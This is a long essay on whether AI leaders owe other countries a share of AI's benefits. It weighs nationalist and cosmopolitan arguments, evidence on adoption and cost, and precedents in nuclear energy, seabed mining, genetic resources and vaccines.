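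Shared contribution can support solidarity too. Writers, publicly funded scientists and data workers in many countries helped build AI, and could see themselves as members of one enterprise. Unlike repayment under the tree of knowledge argument, which goes to people because they contributed, solidarity could include those who contributed nothing, as a health service treats people who have never paid tax. But under Prainsack and Buyx's definition, solidarity exists only where people actually commit themselves to one another, so it cannot by itself show that an unwilling company has a duty to share. It is also usually strongest among citizens of the same country, and nationalists can appeal to it too.

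The Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), the pope's first encyclical, or formal letter on Church teaching, is about safeguarding the human person in the time of AI. Leo signed it on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's 1891 letter on capital and labour. Catholic social teaching holds that God intended the earth's goods for everyone, and that private owners may keep property but must use it with others in mind. In 1991 John Paul II added that know-how and technology had become a form of ownership as important as land.

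Gabriel and Kasirzadeh cite Leo XIV for the view that all of humankind owns natural resources in common, which would give the island fisherman a return on the minerals in every chip. The older letter also gives owners some support. In it, Leo XIII taught that giving to the poor from one's surplus is, except in extreme need, a duty of charity that the law cannot enforce. Religious readers, like philosophers, therefore disagree about whether sharing AI is a matter of charity or of justice.

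### What compatriots owe one another

John Rawls, the most influential modern theorist of equality, is also the best-known opponent of global redistribution. He argued that inequalities within a society are just only if they benefit the worst-off, but he refused to apply this rule between countries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *International Distributive Justice* explains that he gave richer peoples only a duty to assist societies too poor or badly governed to sustain decent institutions. That duty ends once those societies can sustain them. He expected know-how and institutional advice to matter more than money.

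Rawls opposed continuing redistribution between countries partly out of respect for national choices. Suppose two decently governed countries start level, and one spends more on education and research. Making it compensate the other later would treat the other's choice as a misfortune. This is a serious argument in the case of AI, because the United States paid for decades of computer science and its investors put money into AI when success was uncertain. A rich country that spent its money on other things can hardly demand an equal share of the results. The argument is much weaker for Sudan or Haiti because, as the philosopher Kok-Chor Tan points out, many people never had a vote on the policies that made them poor.

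Rawls also thought that a country's wealth depends mainly on its political culture and institutions. If AI made wealth depend instead on who owns the most capable systems, a well-governed country could become poor through no choice of its own. He also condemned inequalities that prevent countries from dealing with one another as equals, for example in negotiating treaties. A state whose AI let it dictate terms to the rest of the world would therefore be a problem under his own principles.

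Thomas Nagel went further than Rawls. In a passage that appears in the Mises Review, he agrees that being born in a poor country is as arbitrary as being born into a poor family. He still denies that justice requires equality between countries. A state forces its citizens to obey laws made in their name, so they are partly responsible for any inequality those laws produce and can demand a justification for it. According to Pomona College's *Nagel on Global Justice* (2018), a set of course notes on his 2005 article, a foreigner whom the government stops from selling goods to a willing buyer cannot make the same demand. The government only has to respect the foreigner's basic human rights.

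An American export control is a close parallel. A Kenyan university wants to buy chips from a willing American company, and the US government forbids the sale. On Nagel's view, nobody asks the Kenyans to accept the American law as their own, so nobody owes them an explanation of why their interests counted for less.

Critics raise two objections to this. The students and teachers in the Pomona discussion noticed that it seems to weaken the case for equality in a dictatorship, where people have less responsibility for the laws. Chinese citizens would then have a weaker claim on China's AI companies than Americans have on theirs, which seems backwards. Other critics, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, point out that coercion crosses borders. Joshua Cohen and Charles Sabel say that no poor country can realistically leave the World Trade Organization, and Arash Abizadeh says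 that states coerce foreigners whenever they police their borders. Nagel's defenders can correctly answer that these are different kinds of coercion. But it still seems odd that a government can use force to keep people out of an arrangement and then owe them no justification because they are outside it.

David Miller defends a more moderate position, which Nils Holtug's critique, *The Cosmopolitan Strikes Back*, summarises as equality among fellow nationals and sufficiency for everyone else. Miller thinks that national communities, like families, are valuable in themselves and could not exist without special duties among their members. This explains why a French government may fund French hospitals before foreign ones of equal need. It justifies less than politicians often claim, because putting fellow nationals first does not permit a government to harm or ignore foreigners.

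### Inventors, investors and shareholders

Companies have a separate defence that does not depend on national loyalty. The people who built frontier AI worked extremely hard at something most experts once thought impossible, and investors risked their money. Fishermen and farmers took no such risk. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that this effort and risk earn developers a larger return. They reject only a claim to exclusive benefit, because one person's invention does not obviously oblige everyone else to refrain from using it.

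The history of the forceps also weakens the case for exclusive claims to an invention. Palfijn invented his version without having seen the Chamberlens', so the family's contribution was to have forceps earlier. Frontier AI looks similar. Rivals often match a leading model within months, so the leader's contribution is mostly to make its capabilities available that much sooner. This understates the contribution somewhat, since rivals catch up partly by copying, but it is hard to justify a permanent claim to AI's benefits with such a short head start.

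The incentive argument concerns future inventions rather than the reward for past ones. If companies expect to give most of their gains away, they will invest less and there will be less to share. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh also accept this. The argument assumes that spreading the benefits is what matters, so it bears on how much to share and when. Volvo could afford to give away a cheap belt because it still sold the cars, but an AI company that gave away its best model would be giving away the product itself.

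A pledge to share extraordinary profits would deter some investment, because investors who back ten risky companies expect most to fail and count on one enormous success to cover the losses. It is therefore too simple to say, as people often do, that sharing only these profits would do little harm because nobody needed them as an incentive. How much investment a pledge would deter depends on its size and the level of profit at which it starts. A small pledge with a high threshold would probably deter very little.

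Managers also have duties to the people whose money they handle. In 1970 the economist Milton Friedman argued that an executive who spends company money on social causes is in effect taxing the shareholders without their consent. His point is about the promises managers make to shareholders. Even if the shareholders ought to give, it does not follow that their manager may give on their behalf, just as a lawyer may not donate a generous client's savings.

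There are several answers to Friedman. Shareholders have moral duties too, since Gabriel and Kasirzadeh count investors among the people responsible for a technology, and a manager cannot owe shareholders help in escaping those duties. Shareholders can also consent in advance, and anyone who bought into a company that had publicly promised to benefit humanity knew the terms. Anthropic was founded as a public benefit corporation, and OpenAI's business became one in 2025. The Delaware law that governs them requires directors to balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people the company affects and a stated public purpose. But only shareholders can sue if directors get the balance wrong, so the law permits generosity but gives the intended beneficiaries no way to enforce it.

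### "Lead first, share later"

Leaders often say that staying ahead and sharing do not conflict in the long run, because a country or company that falls behind will have nothing to share. As an argument for delay, this needs four premises:

1. Most of the benefits are still to come, and only those at the frontier will have them to give.
2. Sharing now would cost the leader its lead, or much of it.
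3. Whoever took over the lead would share less, or would be dangerous.
4. The present leader will share once its lead is secure.

The claim that most of the benefits are still to come is plausible, at least to those who expect AI to improve greatly. The claim that sharing gives up the lead is true of chips, training methods and model weights, so the argument can justify withholding those for a time. It does not justify delay in sharing money or paying for clinics to use a medical AI system.

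Comparing the leader with its likely successor is harder. The worry that the successor would be authoritarian is serious, for poor countries too. The evidence is mixed on whether a successor would be less generous. Chinese companies now give away more of their best models than American ones do. They might stop if they were ahead, since a company with a bigger lead to protect has more to lose by giving models away, but nobody knows how they would behave.

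The promise to share later is the weakest premise. Tech Policy Press describes AI benefit-sharing as a form of soft power, like foreign aid, through which the United States and China compete for allies. If the United States shares because of this rivalry, winning it would remove the motive. The United States would also be more powerful by then, and other countries would have less to bargain with, so nobody could enforce the promise.

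Even if all four premises are true today, the argument may justify waiting for ever. Suppose a company could give away a fund that grows by 10% a year. Waiting another year would always make the gift a tenth larger, so a company that always waits for the larger gift never gives anything. More generally, suppose a gift is worth B today, its value grows at a rate g, and the need it would meet disappears at a rate d, because people die or find help elsewhere. A gift after T years is then worth B × e^((g−d)T). Whenever g is larger than d, this keeps rising with T, so no date is best.

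The same thing happens with a technological lead. If nobody has decided how large a lead would be enough, as nobody in Washington has, the leader can honestly intend to share and never do it.

One remedy is to share a little from the start. If a company's fund of 100 grew by 10% each year and the company then gave away 2% of it, after twenty years it would have given away about 98 and would still hold about 449, compared with 673 if it had given nothing. The other remedy is to fix in advance the date or condition on which sharing begins. Patents work this way. The inventor publishes the method at the start and, about twenty years after applying, loses the right to stop others using it. The Chamberlens had no such deadline and kept their secret for over a century.

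If a leader promises to share once some condition is met, the promise is useful only if others can check that condition. They cannot check "when our lead is secure." They could check "when the gap on a named index reaches twelve months," but the gap may never get that large, and estimates of it already differ by a factor of three depending on the method. The promise would therefore also need a final date, after which sharing begins regardless of the race. Some leaders will refuse to set one because they cannot know how dangerous the world will be in 2035. They could instead promise to share, by a fixed date, only what does not threaten their lead, and keep discretion over the rest, since the race would not justify refusing that.

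### The duty that even nationalists accept

Nagel, Rawls and Miller disagree with one another about justice, yet all three think that people abroad have some moral claim on us. Applied to AI, their positions and the universal claim lead to different duties:

| Position | What an AI leader owes people abroad | When the duty ends |
|---|---|---|
| Nagel | Respect for their basic human rights, and help against starvation and violence | When nobody faces these |
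| Rawls | Help in building institutions that work, mostly through know-how | When every society can govern itself decently |
| Miller | Whatever they need to have enough | When everyone has enough |
| Gabriel and Kasirzadeh | A significant material share in AI's benefits | Not at any fixed level of need |

So even a defender of national priority should accept that a leader must not use AI to help a foreign government persecute its people, and must help where AI is the best way to prevent deaths and the local state cannot provide it, as with flood warnings for a country without a working weather service. This duty outweighs ordinary loyalty to compatriots because, on these views, loyalty never justified letting foreigners die for a slightly larger advantage at home. It also requires little of the leader, even during a race.

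It is less clear that companies have this duty in the same form. Nagel and Rawls wrote about states, and a company can reasonably say that governments should act first and spread the cost through taxes. Where governments do not act, a company that could help at little expense has the same reason to help as anyone else, and its directors could usually defend the spending to shareholders.

The stronger duty, to give everyone a continuing share of AI's gains after their basic needs are met, is still disputed. People will accept it if they think the world economy already binds everyone into a single scheme of cooperation, but not if they think only a state does this. Companies that trained their models on the world's writing have another reason to accept it, which does not depend on any theory of the state, though it would justify paying the writers more than everyone else.

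The line between the two duties may also move. Miller's standard is a decent life, and people's idea of a decent life changes with what is normal. If most of the world comes to rely on AI for a first medical opinion, a country without it will fall below the standard, and nationalists who accept Miller's view will owe that country more than they do now. Rawls's target is a country that can govern itself decently, and that would hardly change unless courts, tax offices and defences against cyberattack came to depend on the latest technology.

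## Does competition spread the benefits without any duty to share?

What AI leaders owe others would matter much less if AI reached everybody anyway. A company that has spent billions training a model can serve one more customer at a small running cost. If several companies have models of similar quality, each has a reason to cut its prices and look for users in every country. The first objection to benefit sharing that Dennis and colleagues list is that competition of this kind may make it redundant. Competition also doesn't depend on promises, which governments may not keep. In 2023, only five of 31 rich countries exceeded the UN's target for foreign aid.

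### How far competition has spread AI

The internet took about 15 years to reach a billion users after the World Wide Web opened it to the public. Conversational AI passed a billion weekly users less than four years after ChatGPT's release, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). This figure is rough because nobody publishes a count across rival services. OpenAI reports nearly a billion weekly users for ChatGPT alone, and several competitors report hundreds of millions each, but many people use more than one service.

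By January 2025, when Dennis and colleagues published their paper, people in most countries could use ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and some of the best models were free to use within limits. The price per token (a word or part of a word) was falling quickly. Some of the leading developers were reportedly losing money, so their investors were in effect subsidizing users.

Competition especially lowers the price of capabilities that are no longer new. The best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, and any company with enough chips can run one and sell the service, so no company can keep charging high prices for what last year's best model could do.

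Companies have also improved their products for foreign customers without being obliged to. In 2023 OpenAI's GPT-3.5 scored about 50% in Japanese on a standard test of knowledge, 20 points below its score in English. By August 2024 its successor, GPT-4o, had cut the gap to nine points. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) lists AI's improved Japanese as one reason the share of people in Japan who use AI rose by a third between early 2025 and early 2026.

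But Japan is a rich country with more than 100 million people. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* found that countries where most people speak a language with little digital text, such as Malawi and Laos, use AI less, even after adjusting for income and internet access. Use in Laos has since grown by almost a third, from a low base. The United Nations panel cites an estimate that more than 1,000 of the world's 7,000 languages already have the speakers and data that AI systems would need. Companies have little commercial reason to include most of these languages.

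### Who uses AI, country by country

Microsoft's figures are the most widely quoted. They are estimates of the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product (one that produces text, images or code) in a given period. Infobae's *El 18,8 % de la población en edad de trabajar* (2026) reports the latest estimate, 18.8% worldwide in the second quarter of 2026. The last two columns below are calculated from Microsoft's percentages.

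| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in points | North's rate divided by South's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

Microsoft describes this as a widening divide, with adoption growing more than twice as fast in the North when measured in percentage points. Proportionally, though, use grew by nearly the same amount over the whole period, 26% in the North and 24% in the South. Microsoft's averages also imply that about four-fifths of working-age people live in the South, along with nearly 70% of AI users and most new users. These figures lend some support to the view that competition is enough. But a person in the South is still only a little more than half as likely to use AI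 as a person in the North, and a year of fierce competition has not changed that.

AI use does not closely follow AI leadership, and a country can evidently use a lot of AI without building the best models. In the second quarter, the United Arab Emirates ranked first in use at 73.3% and Singapore second at 64.3%, while the United States ranked 21st at 33.0%, according to Heute's *Österreich bei KI-Nutzung weltweit auf Platz 18*. IT-Online's *SA holds its own as global AI adoption accelerates* (2026) reports that South Africa stood at 23.1% in the first quarter, ahead of about a hundred of the 147 economies that Microsoft measures.

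These numbers have large errors. Microsoft starts from data that its own products collect, then adjusts for each country's mix of devices, internet access and population. Where few people use Microsoft's products, the estimates depend mostly on these adjustments. Forsal.pl's *AI dodatkowo pogłębia podział świata na bogatą północ i ubogie południe?* adds that a single visit to any of 19 tools counts as use, so someone who tried a chatbot once counts the same as a programmer who depends on one all day. It also points out that Microsoft puts Singapore and the Emirates in the "North".

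China is the biggest uncertainty. Microsoft estimated its rate at 16.4% in the first quarter, but official Chinese statistics are much higher. China has nearly a quarter of the South's working-age people, so if its true rate were twice Microsoft's estimate, the South's average would rise by almost four points, closing about a third of the gap. Microsoft's worldwide figure also suggests that its estimates are low. It puts usage at 18.8% of roughly 5.3 billion working-age people, or about one billion users in a whole quarter, which is hardly more than ChatGPT alone reports in a week.

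Anthropic uses a narrower measure, which compares each country's share of Claude app use with its share of the world's working-age people. In September 2025 Anthropic found that Singapore used Claude 4.6 times as much as expected from its working-age population, India 0.27 times and Nigeria 0.2 times. In January 2026 it reported that national income explained the differences well. The gap between low-use and high-use countries was neither narrowing nor widening, according to a passage quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *India Ranks Among Top Claude Users But Anthropic Flags Widening AI Divide*.

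Anthropic estimates that use of Claude per head is 0.7% higher where GDP per head is 1% higher. A country ten times as rich per head as another would then use Claude about five times as much per head, so use is unequal, but less so than income. Strauss (2026), in *Does GDP per Capita Really Predict AI Adoption?*, disputes the estimate, finding in Anthropic's own data that the relationship does not hold among middle-income countries, where much of the world's population lives. If that is right, governments in those countries may be able to raise AI use a good deal without waiting for incomes to rise. Both analyses cover only Claude, which people use mostly for work.

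### What a month of use costs

In January 2025, Dennis and colleagues calculated the cost of a moderate month of use for a customer paying by the token. They assumed one million input tokens and one million output tokens on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then a leading model. The bill was about $18, a small fraction of monthly income in the United States but about 9% of monthly GDP per head in India and 17% in Ethiopia.

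The percentages imply monthly GDP per head of about $200 in India and $106 in Ethiopia. A model at a tenth of the price would cost $1.80, or 0.9% of monthly GDP per head in India and 1.7% in Ethiopia. For an American, with GDP per head of about $7,000 a month, $18 is roughly a quarter of 1%. The same use would have to cost about 50 cents in India and 27 cents in Ethiopia to be as affordable. An open-weight model can come much closer to those prices than a leading closed one, because its price has to cover little more than chips, electricity and staff.

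A million tokens is a lot of conversation, however. Someone who asks ten questions a day and gets 300-word answers receives about 90,000 words a month, or about 120,000 tokens. If they also send that much, the monthly bill at the 2025 price is just over $2. That is 1% of monthly GDP per head in India and 2% in Ethiopia, and a free version may cover all of it. Most people earn less than GDP per head suggests, but many of them can still afford ordinary chatting.

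Cost is a bigger barrier for businesses. A program that reads thousands of invoices, or an agent that runs for hours on its own, uses far more than a million tokens. An Ethiopian software firm would pay the same price per token as its American competitor while charging its local customers much less. Newer models also write long chains of reasoning before they answer, so the cost of a task can rise even as the price per token falls.

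Subscriptions were even less affordable. ChatGPT Plus cost $20 a month everywhere in January 2025, at least a fifth of average income in the world's poorest countries. Companies could make money by charging less there, as Netflix does, but Dennis and colleagues doubted that companies would cut prices much while they were losing money. They also warned that customers in rich countries could use a virtual private network to pass as locals. Competition gives companies a reason to serve customers who can pay a little, but hardly any reason to serve those who can pay nothing and whom advertisers do not want to reach.

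### What access achieves by itself

Price cuts don't help people who are offline. Microsoft estimates that 90.1% of people in the North and 65.7% in the South have internet access, and that 98.1% and 88.9% have electricity. Among people who are online, about 31% in the North and about 23% in the South used AI in early 2026. That makes the North's rate 1.3 times the South's, compared with 1.8 times for the whole population, so about half of the relative gap disappears. This part of the gap depends on cables, masts and power stations, which AI companies don't compete to provide outside their own data centres.

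The rest of the gap is harder to explain. Among internet users, 70% in the North and 48% in the South have basic digital skills. The United Nations panel distinguishes access to AI from adoption, which means building a system into the way people work. Adoption takes skills, reliable data and some reorganisation. The panel compares it to electricity, which reached factories decades before their productivity clearly rose, because owners first had to redesign the buildings around electric motors. Amandeep Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, said of AI that "the benefits land where institutions, skills and data already exist" (United Nations, 2026).

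Education is a good test of this, because study is a major use of AI in poorer countries. Anthropic (2026) found that coursework makes up a larger share of Claude use in the countries with the lowest GDP per head than anywhere else. The United Nations panel describes a randomised trial, published in 2025, with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye. Some students practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, some with a tutoring version that gave hints and led them through the steps, and some without AI.

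In a trial in Türkiye, students who practised with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better during practice than those without AI, and students with a tutoring version did 127% better. On a later test, the students who had relied on the ordinary chatbot did worse than expected, which suggests that they had learned less. The tutoring version reduced this harm. Türkiye is a middle-income country with schools and electricity, so the trial is weak evidence about the poorest places. It still counts against the view that competition is enough, because companies give away tools close to the ordinary chatbot, and a student in a hurry will probably choose a tool that supplies the answer.

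Health care offers a more encouraging example. In India, AI has helped to screen more than 600,000 people for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, and has saved the sight of thousands of patients at risk. These figures come from a working programme, so they are weaker evidence than a trial. The benefit also depended on a network of clinics that could treat the patients the software identified. In a village without such a network, the same software would identify patients who could not get treatment.

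In Rwanda, health workers responded well to an advice application that translated to and from Kinyarwanda, and later studies in Kenya found better outcomes from similar support in English. The United Nations panel cites another case, in which an assistant in a national health app sorted patients with 93% accuracy, against 85% for a comparable foreign product. The local system made about half as many mistakes, which suggests that the product with the widest reach will not always be the best one for a particular clinic.

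Most of these successes came from systems designed for one purpose and one place, and connected to people who could act on the results. A company can offer a general chatbot in Rwanda at almost no extra cost, but adapting a system to Rwandan clinics is expensive, and the clinics may not be able to pay for it. Health ministries, charities or AI companies would have to cover the rest of the cost, and a duty to share would add most to what the market does in cases like this.

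The field evidence is also limited. Economists have mostly studied AI in rich countries, large firms and formal jobs, and the panel warns that these findings may not apply where two-thirds of the world's workers live.

### Who keeps the gains

Suppose a shopkeeper in Kampala would pay up to $5 a month for help with her accounts and letters, and a free chatbot does the job. She is $5 better off every month, and this doesn't depend on the generosity of any company or government. Economists call this gain consumer surplus, the difference between the most a buyer would pay for something and what she actually pays. Competition is very good at producing it, but little of it is recorded in GDP or company accounts, and people who propose sharing schemes sometimes leave it out.

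Even fierce competition between chatbots does not remove the profits of the companies that supply the chips they run on. The United Nations panel reports that Anthropic was earning revenue at a rate of $47 billion a year and OpenAI $25 billion, out of about $73 billion for the five developers it compares. Much of that revenue pays for chips and data centres, where there is less competition. ASML makes nearly all of the most advanced machines for printing chips, TSMC manufactures most of the best chips, and Nvidia designs most of those for AI. Each can charge well above its costs and pass part of that markup on to every business that uses AI.

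Workers may lose wages even as competition makes AI cheaper. Employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI has fallen by about 15% relative to other workers, but Danish data show almost no effect, so institutions probably matter a good deal. A call-centre worker in Manila could benefit from a free chatbot and still lose her job to a similar system. In an extreme scenario that the panel cites, output rises tenfold while real wages fall sharply, and workers' share of income drops from about 60% towards zero once machines do more than about 80% of tasks. Cheap AI would do little to compensate people who live on their wages. Their governments would struggle to help, because taxes on work would bring in less and the companies making the profits would mostly be abroad.

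Control is the most concentrated of all. The United States and China have about 90% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI supercomputers. American institutions produced 59 notable models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13. The United Nations panel concludes that countries that rely on foreign models can gain access while losing practical control over the safeguards and how well the systems fit local needs. This is true even of services with a billion users, because using a service doesn't give people a vote on how its owner runs it.

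The argument from competition also fits badly with the wish to lead. Free versions and prices below cost may be what Dennis and colleagues call penetration pricing, in which a company gives up profit now to win customers it can charge more later. Users gain while the competition lasts. A government that wants its companies to build a large and lasting lead wants that competition to end, so it cannot rely on competition to share the benefits afterwards. Open-weight models would limit how far a winner could raise its prices, because customers could switch to a slightly older model, but only if some company or state kept paying to train new ones and give them away.

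## What happened when benefits were to be shared in other fields?

If competition leaves too many people out, governments have to arrange the sharing. They have tried this with nuclear energy, minerals on the ocean floor, genetic material and vaccines. In each field a few countries or companies had the means to exploit something valuable, and many others wanted a share of it.

### Nuclear technology in return for restraint

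In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed to the UN General Assembly that the nuclear powers give part of their uranium to a new international agency, which would use it for medicine, farming and electricity around the world. The plan, called Atoms for Peace, was partly self-interested. The Soviet Union had built its own bomb by 1949, and American officials wanted other countries to get their reactors from the United States rather than the Soviet Union.

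The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957 but never became the store of nuclear fuel that Eisenhower had described. Suppliers instead dealt directly with their customers, and the United States helped dozens of countries build research reactors. But India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear explosion in a reactor from Canada, using heavy water from the United States, although both countries had meant their contributions for peaceful use.

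Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, states without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them and agreed to IAEA inspection of all their nuclear material. In return, article IV preserved their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and all parties undertook to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. But article IV specifies no sum of money, number of reactors or date (UNODA, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*).

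Article V of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is the treaty's most precise promise to share benefits. Engineers in the 1960s hoped to dig canals and harbours with nuclear explosions, and the parties agreed that countries without nuclear weapons should get such explosions at a price that excluded research and development. No country ever took up the offer, and hardly anyone wanted the technology. Under a similar rule for AI, companies would charge poor countries for running a model but not for training it.

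The IAEA's aid programme is the easiest part of the bargain to measure. The IAEA's *Technical Cooperation Report for 2024* (2025) gives its funding as €1.114 billion in the ten years to 2024, or about €111 million a year. In 2024 it had €135.4 million and helped 151 countries and territories, by Grossi's count in *IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors*. That is about €900,000 each. The money bought useful things, such as radiotherapy machines for Kenya, Malawi and Niger, and training courses for more than 3,700 people. But it is a small sum, which Anthropic takes in in little more than a day at the revenue rate that the United Nations panel reports.

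Power reactors spread mainly through ordinary sales. Grossi counts 416 of them in 31 countries. Of those countries, 24 have no nuclear weapons, but none is among the world's poorest.

The other side of the bargain, that states would forgo nuclear weapons, has held up fairly well. The IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states in 2024, and only nine states have nuclear weapons, although President Kennedy feared in 1963 that there could be 15 or more by the 1970s. It is hard to say how much of this is due to the sharing of nuclear technology. Germany, Japan and South Korea also had American military protection, which was probably worth more to them than help with reactors.

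In late 2026 the arrangement is under strain. G-77 and China (2026), a statement by the main group of developing countries, acknowledges that states paid 99.6% of the 2025 target for the aid fund. But the group complains that the programme's total new resources fell, that suppliers delay or refuse equipment, and that funding is still not "sufficient, assured and predictable". The IAEA also had trouble paying for its own operations. Its director warned in June that the money would last only until mid-August, according to EEAS's *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), a statement by the EU's diplomatic service.

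The treaty's review conference in May was the third in a row to end without agreement. *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) attributes all three failures to disputes over a single region, this time over Iran. According to the IAEA, Iran did nuclear work in secret until the early 2000s. The United States has since bombed Iran's nuclear sites, and AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026) reports that Iran has not let inspectors into those sites. Other governments could reasonably conclude that the treaty's promises of restraint and peaceful technology are less secure than its text suggests.

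### The seabed as common heritage

In 1967 Malta's ambassador to the UN, Arvid Pardo, warned that a few rich countries would soon be able to mine the ocean floor, and proposed treating it as the common heritage of mankind. Governments adopted this principle in the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea in 1982. They also agreed to create an International Seabed Authority to license mining beyond national waters and share out the proceeds.

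The Convention required more than royalties. A company that wanted to mine had to propose an area large enough for two mines, and the Authority would reserve one for developing countries or for the Enterprise, the Authority's own mining company. The company also had to sell its technology to the Enterprise on fair commercial terms if the Enterprise could not buy it on the open market.

Governments settled these rules before anyone had mined anything, so no company had profits to defend. The countries with the mining technology objected anyway, and President Reagan refused to sign. By 1994 enough countries had ratified the Convention for it to take effect, but hardly any of them were rich. The Authority would have had to begin without most of the funding and mining companies it needed.

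The developing countries gave way in a further agreement in 1994, which cancelled the compulsory sale of technology. The Enterprise and developing countries would have to seek it on the open market or through joint ventures, and if they failed, the Authority could ask companies and their governments to cooperate. The agreement also released rich states from paying for the Enterprise's first mine. Most rich states then joined the Convention. The United States signed the 1994 agreement, but the Senate has never approved it or the Convention.

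The Authority has approved 32 exploration contracts since 2001, but nobody has begun commercial mining, according to Alberts and Alegría in *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size*. The Authority therefore has no mining revenue to share. The reserved areas have also helped developing countries less than their designers hoped. The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, holds contracts in some of them through subsidiaries sponsored by Nauru and Tonga, so much of the profit from these areas would go to foreign investors.

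Since 2025 the United States has been building a rival system. A 1980 law, which Congress intended as a stopgap until there was a treaty, lets companies apply to the US ocean agency, NOAA, for rights in international waters. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to speed up the process, and at least seven companies have since applied. In the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, between Mexico and Hawaii, the areas they hold or have applied for total about half of what the Authority has already set aside for mining. Some overlap with areas reserved for developing countries. NOAA's communications director described the aim as recovering minerals "for the benefit of the United States".

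NOAA certified that a first exploration application, from The Metals Company, met its requirements, a step short of granting a licence. Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026) reports that conservation groups challenged the decision in September 2026. Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026) reports that the company expects a decision on its licence and mining permit by mid-December.

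Developing countries had the votes to write the 1982 rules, but they controlled nothing that a mining ship needs. They may still have some influence over whether anyone buys the minerals. The Authority, the European Commission and some Chinese officials dispute the American legal position, and a manufacturer might hesitate to buy metal if a court could question who owns it.

### Genetic material and the Cali Fund

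Countries with many species control genetic resources that drug and seed companies want. The Convention on Biological Diversity, in force since 1993, established that the benefits of these resources should be shared with the countries and communities that conserve them. Under its Nagoya Protocol, in force since 2014, a company needs permission to collect a physical sample and an agreement on how to share what it earns. A government that dislikes the terms can refuse. Nobody has a reliable total for payments under these agreements because most are private contracts.

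Gene sequencing has weakened this control. Once a researcher uploads a sample's genetic sequence, a company anywhere can download it without asking the country the sample came from. Users make 34 million downloads a year from the three main databases, according to Asianet Newsable's *Global Biodiversity Fund Still Awaits Corporate Payments* (2026), and only 16% of the sequences include a country of origin.

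In 2024, governments agreed on the Cali Fund, which opened in February 2025. Companies that benefit from genetic data should pay it 1% of their profits or 0.1% of their revenue. Small firms are exempt. According to Hindustan Times' *Cali COP16 takeaways*, a company should pay only if it exceeds two of three limits: $20 million in assets, $50 million in sales and $5 million in profit. Half the money is for Indigenous peoples and local communities. IANS's *Now, companies to use data from genetic resources to contribute* (2025) lists artificial intelligence services related to genetic data among the sectors that should contribute.

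A company whose profit is more than a tenth of its revenue pays less under the revenue rate, and a company that makes a loss owes nothing under the profit rate. UA.News' *Cali Fund receives $7,085 against annual $1bn target* (2026) cites an estimate that the 15 largest drug companies, with combined profits of about $161 billion, could have paid $756 million based on their 2025 results. One per cent of those profits is about $1.6 billion, so the estimate seems to be based on most of them choosing the revenue rate.

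Governments hoped the fund would raise about $1 billion a year. By 10 November 2026 it had received $10,588, all from five small companies. The largest payment that UA.News lists is $5,000, from the British firm Prozomix. No large drug, farming or biotechnology company has paid.

Payment into the UN biodiversity fund is voluntary, and no country has passed a law to encourage it. The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* quotes a policy researcher who says that unless incentives are strong and similar across countries, a company has little reason to pay while its rivals pay nothing. Drug companies also object that not every medicine depends on genetic data and that the fund overlaps with existing laws. These objections have some force, but a company that accepted the principle and thought the rate too high could have paid a lower one, and the big companies have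 paid nothing.

A UN summit in Armenia in October 2026 did not resolve this. Asianet reports that governments deferred decisions on the fund's rules until 2028. Krone's *Nicht einmal 10.000 Euro*, which relies on Austria's negotiating minister, reports that they agreed to pay half the money to states and half directly to Indigenous peoples. If so, governments have agreed on how to divide the money without agreeing on how to raise it.

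### Vaccines and virus samples

In 2020 the World Health Organization and two vaccine charities set up COVAX, through which countries would buy COVID-19 vaccines together and distribute them fairly. If rich countries had bought all their doses this way, COVAX would have been the largest customer and could have demanded early deliveries. But most signed their own contracts with manufacturers first, often for several times as many doses as they had people. COVAX then depended heavily on one Indian manufacturer. In March 2021, India restricted exports during a severe wave of infections.

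COVAX aimed to deliver two billion vaccine doses by the end of 2021 but delivered less than half of that. By then, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose, compared with about three in four in rich countries. When it closed at the end of 2023, COVAX had delivered nearly two billion doses to 146 countries and territories. Its organisers estimate that these saved 2.7 million lives in lower-income countries. Most of this help arrived after the donors had protected their own people.

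Governments had already found a firmer arrangement for influenza. Vaccine makers need samples of new flu viruses, and many dangerous strains appear first in Asia. Around the start of 2007, Indonesia stopped sharing its bird flu samples with WHO after learning that an Australian company had used one to develop a vaccine that Indonesians were unlikely to be able to afford. Under the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, agreed in 2011 after four years of negotiation, countries share virus samples through WHO's laboratories. Manufacturers that want the samples sign contracts promising, for example, to donate or sell cheaply a share of their pandemic vaccine, usually around a tenth. Companies that use the laboratory network also pay a combined $28 million a year.

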